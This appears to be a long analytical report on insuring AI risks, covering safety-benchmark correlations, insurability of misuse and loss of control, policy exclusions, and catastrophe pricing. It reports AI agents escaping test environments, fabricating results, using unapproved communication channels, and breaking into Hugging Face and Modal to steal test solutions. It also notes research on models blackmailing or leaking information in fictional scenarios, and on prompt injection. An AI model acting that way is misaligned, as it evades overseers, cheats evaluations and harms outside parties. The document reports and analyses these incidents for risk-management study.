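An error rate could still be indirect evidence about the risk of rare, severe harm. A developer that checks its data, investigates failures and monitors its products may also work harder to prevent misuse. If so, a low error rate would be a sign of a careful developer, and careful developers would have fewer disasters.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. The researchers tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on general assistant tasks and simulated airline customer service. Besides accuracy, they measured whether agents gave consistent results when repeating a task, handled changes in wording and could predict when they were likely to fail. Accuracy improved much more than overall reliability did. But in the customer-service tasks, the most capable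 models from each company also broke the fewest rules, such as those on verifying a customer's identity and charging the right amount.

Most rule violations in these tests were ordinary mistakes, most commonly wrong charges or refunds. The researchers did not test attacks. Their severity scale weights a low-severity violation at 0.25 and a high-severity one at 1, so the worst possible action counts only four times as much as a minor one. They leave safety out of their overall reliability score because an average could hide an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm the other 1%. They also warn that an agent can act consistently and estimate its own limits accurately while pursuing goals its user doesn't want.

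Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, looked more directly at severe misbehaviour. They compared up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025 using rank correlations, which run from −1 when two measures put the models in opposite orders to +1 when the orders are identical. They combined two tests of general knowledge into one score and compared it with three other results:

| What they compared with the knowledge score | Correlation in the original group | Correlation in a larger group |
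|---|---:|---:|
| Success at customer-service tasks | +0.60 | not measured |
| Avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios | −0.44 | −0.16 |
| Refusing harmful requests despite jailbreaks | +0.08 | +0.34 |

Models that knew more were better at their jobs, but in the original group they were somewhat more likely to blackmail people or leak information. That relationship weakened when the researchers expanded the group to about 40 models. The link between knowledge and resisting jailbreaks grew stronger. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty, so neither result is settled. Sehwag and colleagues also found that a model's general capability was only weakly related to how often it chose harmful tools.

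Wang and colleagues also compared models' results on three safety tests with their task success, which is closer to an error rate than a knowledge score is. After adjusting for general knowledge, they found no clear relationship. With about 20 models, however, they could reliably detect only a correlation of around 0.62 or more, so they could easily have missed a moderate one.

The strongest correlation, +0.72 after adjusting for knowledge, was between two tests of obedience to harmful requests. Models that did less of the work in AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, were also better at refusing harmful requests under jailbreaks. This is encouraging for insurers that test directly for misuse, although some agreement is unsurprising because the tests measure similar behaviour. AgentHarm also counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model with one of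 the lowest knowledge scores, had the best AgentHarm result, perhaps partly because it was not capable enough to do more damage.

The developer mattered too, as models with similar knowledge scores often differed in safety when they came from different companies. Trout and colleagues describe a similar result for copyright. When researchers tried to extract protected books from models of comparable capability, their success varied widely, apparently because the companies used different safeguards. These findings fit the idea that careful developers make safer models, but an insurer would learn more by examining the safeguards than by inferring them from accuracy on ordinary tasks.

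Public records suggest that frequency and severity can also move in opposite directions over time. The insurance company AIUC built one index of reported AI incidents and another of AI use. According to Trout and colleagues, each year from 2023 to 2025 incidents roughly doubled while use grew about four and a half times, so incidents per unit of use fell by around 80% over the period. An insurer that tracked only this rate would have thought the risk was falling quickly. Over a similar period, however, the worst individual cases became more serious. A 2022 case involving Air Canada's chatbot cost the airline less than C$1,000. By 2025, a solar company in Minnesota was suing Google, alleging that false claims in its AI search results had cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts, and families had begun filing wrongful death suits over AI systems. The indices are rough, and more people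 using AI for more important work would produce some larger losses even if the models were no more dangerous.

### How much information is left

A simple calculation can estimate how much an insurer might learn about catastrophic risk from an error rate, if careful developers' models both make fewer errors and are less likely to cause a disaster. Suppose half of all developers are careful, and each of their models has a 0.5 in 1,000 chance a year of causing a €100 billion disaster. For careless developers' models, the chance is 2 in 1,000, which makes the average 1.25 in 1,000. Suppose also that 80% of careful developers can meet a strict accuracy target, compared with 40% of careless ones.

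Two-thirds of the developers that meet the target are careful, and the average chance of disaster across all those that meet it is 1 in 1,000. Learning that a developer has met the target therefore lowers the insurer's estimate of the risk by a fifth and its estimate of the expected harm by €25 million a year. Under a €15 million limit, the insurer's expected payment falls by at most €3,750.

This example probably overstates how informative the error rate is. The results from Rabanser and colleagues give some reason to think that better models break fewer rules, but those of Wang and colleagues are compatible with no link to severe misbehaviour, or even with better models being more prone to it. The error rate is at most a weak signal of catastrophic risk, and with a low coverage limit, almost none of that signal affects the price.

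A direct test of resistance to misuse could be better at distinguishing careful developers from careless ones. If 90% of careful developers and only 10% of careless ones passed, the average chance of disaster among those that passed would be 0.65 in 1,000, about half the original figure. The insurer would learn something important about the developer, but its expected payment under the same limit would fall by no more than €9,000.

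## Whether misuse and loss of control can be insured

Testing how well a model resists misuse can change the price of a policy only if the policy covers misuse. Insurers refuse many risks, and researchers often explain which ones with a checklist from Berliner's *Limits of Insurability of Risks* (1982). Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense it into six conditions:

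1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate how likely the loss is and what it would cost.
3. Losses to different policyholders are independent.
4. There is a ceiling on how large the loss can be.
5. The premium is high enough for the insurer and low enough for the buyer.
6. The policyholder does not cause the loss on purpose.

House fires meet all six. Insurers have long records of what fires cost, one fire rarely spreads to thousands of other customers, and a fire can't destroy more than the house and what is in it. Insurers also don't pay an owner who burns the house down deliberately.

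Leung and colleagues apply the conditions to drift and to the failure of a model that many companies use. They don't score misuse or loss of control against the conditions, so the three middle columns below extend the test to those risks. Each policyholder is a company that sells an AI system. A "customer" has an account with that company, while a "stranger" has no contract with it, such as a hacker who hides instructions on a web page for an AI agent to read.

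| Condition | Drift | Misuse by a customer | Misuse by a stranger | Loss of control | Failure of a shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assessable odds | Yes | For common misuse | For common crimes | For minor incidents | Partly |
| Independent losses | Yes | Partly | Partly | Doubtful | No |
| Bounded maximum | Yes | Not in the worst cases | Not in the worst cases | Not in the worst cases | No |
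| Affordable price | Yes | With a low limit | With a low limit | With a low limit | No |
| No intentional act | Yes | Usually | Yes | Usually | Yes |

Giving drift full marks seems generous. In the earlier fraud example, drift accounted for more than 97% of the expected payout, and the insurer had to use its own judgement to estimate the probability. A recession could also make one loan model fail at many credit unions at the same time. Drift is insurable mainly because the losses are small enough that an insurer can survive misjudging them.

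Whether a loss from misuse can be insured depends on whether it is an accident from the policyholder's point of view, even if the attacker deliberately chose a weak target. Insurers cover burglary, for example, although burglars prefer unlocked houses.

The odds are harder to estimate. People misuse AI often enough for insurers to collect cases. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance* (2025) classified 133 incidents from less than six months of 2025 in a public database, 81 of them as misuse. But nobody knows how many incidents went unreported or how many harmless uses there were for each harmful one, so the count doesn't give a rate. Xu and colleagues could match all but one of 10,037 public cyber incidents to a kind of loss in their pricing method for agents, such as leaked or deleted data, but they did not try to estimate how often agents would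 cause those losses.

Past cyber losses were more independent of each other than one might expect. Of the 994 that Biener, Eling and Wirfs (2015) found in a database of publicly reported business losses for *Insurability of Cyber Risk*, only 16.8% were linked to a loss at another firm. But their data ended in 2009, and a jailbreak that works on one popular model can now help criminals wherever that model is sold.

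Their figures also show why a ceiling on losses can mislead. A policy with a $50 million limit would have covered 92% of the losses in full, but the worst 5% averaged $677 million each and made up about five-sixths of the total amount lost. A single money-laundering case at the Bank of China, which not everyone would call a cyber loss, accounts for a third of that total. Biener and colleagues conclude that the maximum loss is manageable, partly because insurers set limits. That is true for the insurer. A $25 million limit would also cap the insurer's loss from a biological attack, but it would leave nearly all of the harm uninsured.

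### Whose crime it is

Insurance can cover deliberate damage if someone other than the policyholder causes it. A shopkeeper can claim if an arsonist burns down the shop, for example, but not if the shopkeeper set the fire. Cyber insurance relies on this distinction. Of the 994 losses, 903 came from people's actions, which include hacking and theft as well as honest mistakes. The typical cyber policies that Biener and colleagues describe cover lost profits after a hack, and some also cover ransom payments.

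Ransom cover comes close to breaking another of Berliner's rules, that insurance should not encourage crime. Criminals have more reason to attack companies whose insurers will pay the ransom. Trout and colleagues call this third-party moral hazard and give it as one reason insurers will always struggle to price or control the criminal misuse of AI. They add that insurance can't replace law enforcement.

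A crime committed with AI may involve three policyholders: the criminal, the victim and the company that made the system. The criminal can't insure the crime, but the victim can often insure against it. In 2024 criminals used a deepfake of Arup's chief financial officer in a video conference to get the company to transfer $25 million. Coalition, a cyber insurer, has since added cover for the cost of responding to a deepfake. According to Leung and colleagues, a victim's ability to recover the stolen money as well may depend on the wording of a separate crime policy.

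The company that made the system would need liability cover, which would pay out only if someone held the company responsible. It matters here whether the criminal was a customer, because a company can check who its customers are, watch how they use the model and close their accounts. If a customer used the model to plan an attack, a court would probably ask why the company failed to notice. Before selling the policy, an insurer can ask how the company would detect such misuse. People who aren't customers are harder to screen, so for them the insurer has to look at how well the system withstands attacks.

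A company can also lose its cover through its own conduct. Leung and colleagues treat "AI-washing", in which a company knowingly exaggerates its AI to investors, as privately uninsurable because it is intentional. An insurer might refuse to cover a developer that advertised safeguards it knew it did not have for the same reason. Carelessness is different, because liability insurance exists mostly to cover it.

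Leung and colleagues say that "shadow AI", the use of AI tools at work without permission, fails the condition on intent because the employee acts deliberately. But the employer is the policyholder, and the cyber policies in the 2015 study cover an employer's liability when its staff steal confidential data.

### Loss of control

Loss of control in the broad sense has already happened. *OpenAI's rogue AI agents expose a gap in cyber coverage* (Rosanes, 2026) says that a May 2026 report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, documented 44 cases of misaligned behaviour by AI agents. The cases included escapes from test environments and fabricated results, and they involved agents from all the major developers. An insurer could start to estimate how often such behaviour occurs.

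Those cases give no basis for estimating the probability of a disaster from which nobody regains control, because none of them was that kind of disaster. Trout and colleagues expect almost no private cover for losses above $50 billion, and they point out that "no institution can insure extinction risks". But they think covering smaller disasters with the same causes might help control the larger risk.

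Failures of AI agents are unlikely to be independent, because developers run many copies of the same model. If one copy gets round a safeguard, the others have the same ability to do so and often the same reasons. The copies may also communicate with each other. An insurer that treated each agent as a separate risk could badly underestimate the chance of many losses at once.

An agent may deceive its developer or break into a computer on purpose, in the ordinary sense of the phrase, even though the developer didn't want it to. Trout and colleagues ask whether such behaviour would trigger an exclusion for intentional acts, and say that traditional policies don't adequately address the question. The agent isn't the policyholder, which is a good argument for cover. The argument against cover is that a developer that had seen its agents do this before, and ran them again with the same safeguards,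 knowingly took the risk.

### When one model fails everywhere

Leung and colleagues consider dependence on a few foundation models the only really new insurability problem in their study. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google supply most of these models.

Suppose an insurer covers 5,000 companies, each with a 1% chance a year of a $5 million loss. Its expected payout is $250 million a year. If the losses are independent, there will be about 50 claims in a typical year and about 70, or $350 million, in the worst year in 200. If all the losses come from one shared model, the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $25 billion in the remaining year. The expected payout is still $250 million, but the insurer now needs about 70 times as much money to cover the worst year in 200. It would have to charge for that capital, and Leung and colleagues think nobody would buy the insurance at a premium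 that included the charge.

Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also damage many houses at once. Leung and colleagues point out that a hurricane comes from outside the insured businesses and that its strength can be measured. When a model starts giving worse answers to one type of question, there is no comparable measure of severity, and people may not agree on when the failure began.

A single decision by a provider can alter the risk for everyone who builds on its model. Trout and colleagues give the example of OpenAI, which made GPT-4o more agreeable in 2025, then reversed the update about a week later after many users found it sycophantic. They say the danger is reduced because providers offer several families of models that fail in different ways, and because most application developers have a backup from another provider. A backup is more useful in an outage, which everyone notices,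 than when a model makes errors that go unnoticed.

Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude these losses for now, but the exclusion could be difficult to apply. If a company's chatbot invents a refund policy, the fault may lie in the foundation model or in how the company set up the chatbot. Without detailed logs it is often impossible to tell which, and the insurer and the policyholder would each benefit from a different answer.

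### What the products claim to cover

Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Fourteen are products that expressly cover AI, six are older policies such as cyber and crime insurance, and six are exclusions or expected exclusions. For each of the 1,430 combinations, three people independently decided whether the insurer's public statements amounted to affirmative cover, silence that left room for argument, an exclusion or no position. They used language models to find and check sources but made the decisions themselves. They discussed any disagreements and chose the more cautious answer if they still couldn't agree.

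The insurer had no public position in about two-thirds of the combinations. The coders found affirmative cover in 243 combinations, or 17%. AIUC's liability policy covered 44 threats, Armilla's covered 30, and Munich Re's aiSure covered 12.

aiSure's 12 include hallucination, drift and bias, as one would expect from performance insurance. But they also include jailbreaks, data poisoning (tampering with the data a model learns from) and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read. All three are things an attacker does. If the public statements are accurate, performance cover can therefore extend to some kinds of misuse, provided that the attack makes the insured system perform badly. That condition leaves out a model that performs very well for a criminal.

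"Rogue agents" is a separate threat in the study. Five products affirmatively cover it: the liability policies from Armilla, AIUC and Testudo, Coalition's AI cover within its cyber insurance, and a policy for autonomous systems from Apollo, an insurer at Lloyd's. aiSure has no public position on it. Specialist insurers therefore already claim to cover a form of loss of control, which most discussions of the subject treat as uninsurable. They can do so because their policies have limits and the threat includes losses far smaller than a catastrophe, such as an agent deleting a customer's database.

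The coders found no product with affirmative cover for a failed foundation model. They found a few policies under which a single company might argue for a payment, but none that protects insurers against losses accumulating across all their clients.

These results probably overstate the cover available. If an insurer's website named a threat, the coders normally counted it as covered without seeing the contract. The policy itself might pay only when a model gets worse, as Armilla's first liability policy did, or it might have a low limit or a long list of exclusions. Leung and colleagues acknowledge this and call their count of affirmative cover an upper bound. The count would have been much smaller if they had required the wording of actual policies.

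None of the specialist products has a proper published claims history. *Coverage Without Casualties?*, a companion paper by four of the same researchers, instead compared the 55 threats with 3,054 public incidents from 2024 to 2026. Seven products covered drift, which appeared in none of the incidents, and only three covered deepfake fraud, the most common recent threat. Munich Re has described paying for drift, so it isn't harmless. *Standardized Threat Taxonomy* also found few cases of drift and suggests that companies usually keep such failures to themselves. Public incidents are therefore a poor guide to what insurers pay for, and the insurers' own records are private.

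### Exclusions in ordinary policies

Most businesses have never bought a specialist AI policy. They have general liability insurance, which pays if the business injures someone or damages their property, and perhaps cyber and professional cover. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so a claim involving it might well have succeeded.

Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies from January 2026. The forms define generative AI as a system that is trained on data and can create content or responses. Trout and colleagues note that this definition covers both a chatbot that writes an email and an agent that acts on its own, although the two carry very different risks.

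W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, went further. In late 2025 it filed an "absolute" AI exclusion for policies that protect company directors and professionals, and a separate one for general liability. Leung and colleagues found that the absolute exclusion covers 39 of their 55 threats, including rogue agents. They counted only three for the Verisk forms because they included only threats that the published wording directly names. They expect those forms to exclude much more in practice, since a court could read "arising out of" generative AI very broadly.

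Other insurers, including AIG, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance, have filed exclusions, and Trout and colleagues report that US regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms. Not every insurer has to use them. Where they do apply, they clearly rule out cover that was previously open to dispute. Trout and colleagues think this is healthy for insurers, who had never charged for the risk, but they worry that insurers who leave the market will find it hard to return. Munich Re's head of AI insurance expects companies to start buying back the cover they have lost.

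AI exclusions in a company's general liability policy may most hurt people who have no contract with the company. If its AI agent causes a fire or a death, that policy is the obvious source of compensation for such victims. If the policy excludes AI, they would have to rely on whatever specialist cover the company had bought or on the company's own money.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

An incident in July 2026 allows a more practical test. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents escaped from their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Rosanes reports that 1,200 agents exchanged messages on a channel OpenAI had not approved and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Nobody had told them to attack, and Hugging Face believes they were trying to cheat by stealing the solutions to the test. OpenAI said its models had hacked Hugging Face inadvertently,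 according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Hacked Another Company's Systems by Mistake* (2026).

The models also got into a customer's account at Modal, a cloud platform, as Claims Journal's *OpenAI Models Accessed Cloud Platform Before Hugging Face Hack* (2026) reports. No insurance claim over any of this seems to be public, so how a policy would have applied has to be inferred.

An accuracy guarantee would almost certainly have paid nothing, because this was an internal test with no buyer and no guaranteed figure. If OpenAI had instead sold the agents to a security company and guaranteed that they would solve 80% of their tasks, a successful break-in could have raised the score, because an agent that steals the solution may well be marked as having solved the task. If the score had fallen below 80%, the money would have gone to the security company, not to Hugging Face.

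A vendor could instead guarantee, for example, that its agents will never act outside their permissions. The break-in would have breached that promise, but the vendor would still owe compensation only to its own customers.

A liability policy might have paid if Hugging Face had made a claim and OpenAI had been legally responsible. The five products marketed as covering rogue agents look the most promising, though a policy written for products in use might not extend to a laboratory experiment. A policy that pays only if the AI performs worse than before would be little help, since these agents were, if anything, too capable. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents had hijacked Hugging Face users' accounts and looked for weaknesses in the site as early as May. If OpenAI had noticed this and then bought a policy in June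 without disclosing it, the insurer would have had good grounds to refuse payment.

Even an insurer that agreed to pay would have to decide how many events there had been, because policies often apply the deductible and the limit to each event. Suppose the deductible is $1 million and the limit $5 million, and three victims lose $4 million each. The insurer pays $5 million if the losses count as one event, and $9 million, or $3 million per victim, if they count as three. With smaller losses, a single event can bring the larger payment. If each victim loses $900,000, the insurer pays $1.7 million for one event and nothing for three. Trout and colleagues note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the World Trade Center were one event or two. The number of events would also be open to dispute if seven hundred cooperating agents caused the losses. Trout and colleagues warn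 that the usual tests, such as whether things happened at the same time and place, don't suit digital losses.

Hugging Face's quickest route to compensation was probably its own cyber policy, if it had one. Such policies commonly cover investigations, repairs and lost profits after a hack, and many require only that someone gained unauthorised access. Rosanes is less confident, arguing that insurers did not write standard cyber policies for this sort of event and that the policies do not make clear who is liable. A policy that required a malicious act by a person, for example, could complicate a claim. If the insurer paid, it could then try to recover the money from OpenAI, a step called subrogation. The developer might therefore bear the cost, but only if the law held it responsible.

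In the meantime, Hugging Face had to pay to deal with an intrusion. OpenAI paused the training of its latest models for two weeks to make its research systems more secure, which must have been expensive. Business interruption insurance probably wouldn't cover a voluntary pause. No dollar figure for either company's losses seems to be public.

### A similar case at Anthropic

*OpenAI escaped and hacked just days ago* (Sellers, 2026) reported at the end of July that Anthropic's Claude had done much the same thing. An accuracy guarantee would have been just as irrelevant here. A liability claim over such a break-in would be easier if it began with an ordinary human mistake, such as accidentally connecting a test system to the internet. The victims could argue that whoever made the mistake was careless, without having to explain why the model behaved as it did. Insurers have long covered such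 mistakes, but an AI exclusion could still defeat the claim because the loss would also have arisen from an AI system.

The two companies' cases were also similar enough to worry an insurer that covered both. Different models had broken into outside systems, and the reports came days apart. If the cases had a common cause, such as similar training or testing methods, the losses would be much less independent than an insurer would expect from covering two separate companies.

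### The market in autumn 2026

The study of 55 threats describes the market in May 2026, before the break-ins. The insurance press reacted to them quickly. Garlick (2026) asked in *Autonomous AI agent 'escapes' and hacks another company* whether cyber insurance was ready. Two days later, Snape (2026) reported in *Agentic AI attacks could drive higher cyber claim frequency, experts warn* that experts expected claims to become more common. *Insurance Journal* was still compiling the cases in October, in Ortutay's *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

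Insurers do not seem to have adopted standard wording for this kind of loss by then. A company that wanted protection against its own AI agents could buy a specialist policy with a limit in the tens of millions of dollars, or hope that its cyber insurer would not object to covering the loss. Leung and colleagues predict that insurers will start to set special limits on losses from a failed model provider, or exclude them outright, and that companies in some heavily exposed industries will try insuring each other.

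## Whether insurers can price catastrophes without a record of losses

Nobody has claims data for an AI catastrophe. Insurers have almost none for reactor meltdowns, but they cover them by modeling how a loss would come about. They identify what could start an accident and estimate how often that might happen, what damage would follow and how much of it the policy would pay for. Trout finds such models in insurance for natural catastrophes, nuclear power, terrorism, pandemics and large cyberattacks.

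In the simplest version, catastrophes of one kind strike at random, at an average rate of λ a year, and each does damage averaging ξ. The expected loss per year is

λ × ξ

A disaster with a 1-in-500 chance each year and an average cost of $20 billion has an expected loss of $40 million a year. An insurer would normally get both numbers from claims statistics. Without them, it has to rely on engineers, scientists and people who are good at imagining how disasters could happen.

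### Turning a story into a price

The US government already has insurers do part of the work of pricing a catastrophe without a record of losses. Its Terrorism Risk Insurance Program, set up after the attacks of September 11, 2001, shares the cost of very large terrorist attacks with insurers. Once a year, the Treasury describes a hypothetical attack and asks insurers to estimate its cost. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 on a Tuesday morning, with a light wind blowing north-east. Insurers estimate the property damage, lost business and workers' medical bills.

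*We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* (Carpenter, Douplitzky-Lunati and Purohit, 2026) proposes an exercise for AI similar to the one for terrorism. The terrorism exercise is mandatory for all but the smallest insurers, and more than 700 probably took part in 2017. The programme costs only $4 million to $7 million a year. In the 2026 scenario, terrorists blow up a hijacked cargo plane over data centres in Virginia while malware disables a large cloud provider.

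Carpenter had already worked out a fuller procedure with other colleagues. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that someone has imagined and those that nobody has thought of. Their procedure is meant to get more of them imagined before they happen:

1. An agency writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, setting out who does what and in which order.
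2. A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is and how much it would cost.
3. The underwriters also update their estimates for catastrophes that have really happened.
4. The agency combines all the estimates into a new figure for the total risk and publishes it with the story.
5. The agency writes another story, and the process starts again.

In one of the paper's examples, a terrorist asks an AI model for a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces five vials of it in a laboratory and spreads it through twenty New York subway cars. About 5,000 people ride in those cars before the system shuts down. A scenario this specific gives underwriters something definite to price and shows where someone could have intervened. For example, the developer could have watched for such requests, and the security services could have checked laboratories for the ingredients.

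The paper compares this procedure with that of an analyst who relies on past events and notices an imagined risk only with probability π. On average, that analyst underestimates the expected loss by (1 − π) × λ × ξ. If π is 25% for the $40 million risk above, the average underestimate is $30 million a year. The gap is largest at the start and narrows if other people think of the same dangers on their own.

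This result depends on the underwriters being right on average. In their main analysis, Carpenter and colleagues assume that errors in the estimates average out to zero, so they make the total less precise but don't bias it. Real underwriters might share a mistaken belief about how hard it is to make a nerve agent, and further rounds would not correct it. Frightening stories can also lead people to exaggerate a risk. Carpenter and colleagues argue that separating the storytellers from the underwriters helps, since the underwriters are free to judge a vivid story very unlikely. That seems sensible, but the paper is theoretical and doesn't test whether two groups of underwriters would give the same story similar odds.

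The terrorism programme doesn't show whether insurers can price catastrophes without a record of losses, because it has them estimate how much an attack would cost but not how likely it is. Cost is easier to estimate because an attack with a pathogen fills hospitals and closes businesses whether or not an AI model helped to plan it, so insurers can use what they know about other disasters. They have much less information for estimating how many more attacks there would be because of AI.

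The story is so detailed that the exact attack it describes, on those subway lines on a particular February morning, has a negligible probability, even if attacks of that general kind don't. The underwriters therefore have to price the whole class of attacks that the story represents, and the agency has to make sure that the same attack isn't counted under two stories.

### How insurers have priced earlier catastrophes

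Trout thinks insurers price recognised risks fairly well but fail on risks they never considered. He bases this view on their record with nuclear accidents, terrorism, pandemics and cyberattacks. His main yardstick is the loss ratio, the share of premiums that insurers pay out in claims. Insurers usually aim for 40% to 60%, and a ratio above 90% suggests that they charged too little or had an unexpectedly bad year.

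Nuclear power is his best case. In the 1950s, American utilities were reluctant to build reactors without affordable insurance. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 required them to carry insurance, settled who would be liable for an accident, and promised government money for losses above the private coverage. Insurers formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects each plant and charges more for any weaknesses it finds. Its ratings correlate with government regulators' reports and the industry's own safety index, so the pool seems able to tell safer plants from riskier ones.

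A 1981 study worked backwards from nuclear premiums and found that insurers were allowing for about one serious accident in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned estimate was one in every 20,000 years. A retrospective study in 1992 showed that the insurers had been closer to the truth. This is impressive, but there are reasons for caution. Premiums cover more than expected claims, which would make the implied accident rate look higher unless the 1981 study allowed for it. That study also appeared two years after the accident at Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have been learning from experience. They were also pricing only the first part of a disaster's losses, up to the limit of their pool's cover, which is now about $500 million and has hardly grown since 1957 after inflation.

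Insuring terrorism went much worse. Before September 2001, American insurers usually included it in commercial policies at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, more than any previous event. Many then excluded terrorism or raised their prices steeply. At Chicago's O'Hare Airport, the premium per dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Trout and colleagues write that bank loans often required insurance that borrowers could no longer buy, so construction projects stopped and airlines could not fly. They put the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 dollars, of which lives and property account for $56 billion.

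Trout is only partly right to treat this as a failure to foresee the risk. Earlier attacks, in the United States and elsewhere, had cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center itself in 1993. Insurers knew that terrorism happened and charged nothing to cover it, but they hadn't imagined an attack on this scale.

Life insurers came through Covid-19 fairly well because they plan for epidemics and European rules require them to hold capital for one. But they also had data on past epidemics, so they are a poor example of pricing without a record of losses. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income were unprepared for long lockdowns. Many believed they had excluded pandemics, but courts ruled against them. Those insurers had evidently thought of pandemics, so some of the losses came from bad drafting rather than a failure to foresee the risk. AI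 policies may have the same problem, because their wording is still unsettled.

For cyber insurance, Trout relies partly on NotPetya, malware that spread worldwide in 2017 and caused about $3 billion of insured losses. American cyber insurers still had a loss ratio of only 32.4% that year, lower than before, and he concludes that they had successfully priced in such events. But $3 billion of claims would be 32.4% of premiums only if premiums exceeded $9 billion, and the American cyber market was far smaller. Much of the loss fell on insurers abroad or on other kinds of policy. The drug company Merck, for instance, claimed $1.4 billion under its property insurance. Cyber insurers did well in 2017 partly because property insurers were providing silent cover for cyber losses, which they had never priced.

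Later evidence fits Trout's view better. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost insurers between $400 million and $1.5 billion, but premiums did not rise much. He acknowledges that exclusions and low limits for catastrophes have helped keep cyber insurance profitable. He attributes the surge in claims in 2020 and 2021 to the pandemic, which encouraged attackers and sent employees home to work on poorly protected computers, while Schwarcz and Wolff attribute it to ransomware. If every bad year for a recognised risk is counted as the effect of an unrecognised one, no evidence can disprove Trout's rule.

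The record supports the narrower claim that insurers can stay in business while covering a catastrophe they have named, provided they cap payouts and exclude the risks that worry them most. Only nuclear power offers much evidence that they can also estimate the odds with few past losses, but reactors change slowly and engineers understand how they work. AI-assisted pathogens and loss of control are recognised risks, so they pass Trout's test, but insurers often respond to a newly recognised risk by refusing to cover it. In the 1990s, for example, insurers excluded losses from the computer failures feared at the turn of the millennium and pressed customers to fix their machines.

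### A mandate for a few developers

Trout expects insurers to refuse to cover AI catastrophes too, or to charge exorbitant prices, so he wants the law to require coverage. He thinks a badly designed requirement would achieve very little. If thousands of companies had to buy $100 million of general AI liability insurance, insurers would compete for the business, exclude catastrophes wherever the law let them, and wait for claims to learn whether their prices were right. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company, and no outsider would examine the risk.

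Trout's preferred mandate would apply only to the few frontier developers, and only to catastrophes named in the law. Each developer would need at least about $2 billion of cover. The policies could not exclude failures of critical infrastructure, harm from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, or systemic failures of AI agents. Cover from captive insurers would not count, and the insurer would need a high rating for financial strength. It might also have to search systematically for new threats, as insurers do under the terrorism programme. The mandate concentrates on very large accidents that hurt outsiders, the part of his accident matrix where he thinks insurance does the most for safety.

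After talking to insurers, Trout expects that a few would sell up to a few hundred million dollars of this cover, but he thinks hardly any would sell much more than $500 million. He expects the yearly price to be roughly 6% to 10% of the limit, so a $200 million policy would cost $12 million to $20 million a year. Cyber insurance typically costs 0.05% to 0.5% of the limit.

These figures come from conversations in which nobody had to commit money, and they are a poor guide to how likely insurers think a catastrophe is. If an insurer planned to pay out half of its premiums in claims, a price of 6% to 10% would imply a total loss once every 20 to 33 years. But insurers usually charge much more when they don't understand a risk, so their real estimate of the likelihood could be far lower. At the same rates, a $2 billion policy would cost $120 million to $200 million a year. A large developer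 could afford that, but Trout estimates that the ordinary market would not supply such a policy.

### A mutual owned by the developers

To fill the gap, Trout wants developers to set up a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If they didn't, the government could make the insurance industry form a joint pool and offer the cover at a higher price. A mutual returns its surplus to its members, so each member gains when the others have fewer accidents. Developers could lend it engineers, who would know far more about the models than an ordinary underwriter. American nuclear operators have such a mutual, and Trout notes that nearly all the best-known cases of insurers making their customers safer involve mutuals.

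*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also calls for a mutual of frontier developers. The mutual would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool their spending on safety research. Dattani is a founder of AIUC, where Trout works.

The mutual's weak point is its funding. Suppose five developers each paid in $100 million a year. If one of them caused a $2 billion disaster in the first year, the mutual would have $500 million and need another $1.5 billion. If the disaster bankrupted that developer, the other four would each owe $375 million, perhaps just as investors were pulling out of the whole industry. Trout and colleagues propose that the mutual work with traditional insurers and reinsurers, but they don't expect those companies to supply most of the money.

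A mutual might have a reason to oppose higher standards. In a negligence case, courts tend to compare a company's precautions with normal practice in its industry. If one developer's new safeguard became normal practice, every member without it would be easier to sue, and the mutual would pay the claims. This is another reason for Trout's preference for strict liability, which applies whether or not a company was careless.

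A Lawfare proposal called shared residual liability would spread the cost of a catastrophe without a mutual insurer. If the damages exceeded what the responsible developer could pay, the other frontier developers would have to share the rest. They would have good reason to monitor one another, but a careful company could end up paying for damage caused by a rival it had no power to restrain.

### Catastrophe bonds

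Investors have far more money than insurers do, and they can use some of it to provide cover through a catastrophe bond. They put the money into a special company, which keeps it in safe assets. Whoever wants the cover pays the investors a yearly fee. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the money pays for the damage. Otherwise the investors get it back when the bond ends. Insurers already use these bonds for hurricanes and earthquakes.

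AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) applies the idea to frontier developers. It assumes that investors would expect to lose 2% of their money a year and would want another four to six times that amount for taking the risk. The fee would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

of the money invested. If five developers each paid $10 million a year, the total of $50 million would buy roughly $350 million to $500 million of cover. The article thinks the market could grow to between $3 billion and $5 billion within years.

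The 2% is a guess. If the true figure were 10%, a 10% fee would only just cover the expected losses, and nobody would have a reason to invest. The article suggests that a failed sale would show that investors thought the risk was higher than developers had assumed, but a sale could also fail because investors didn't understand the product.

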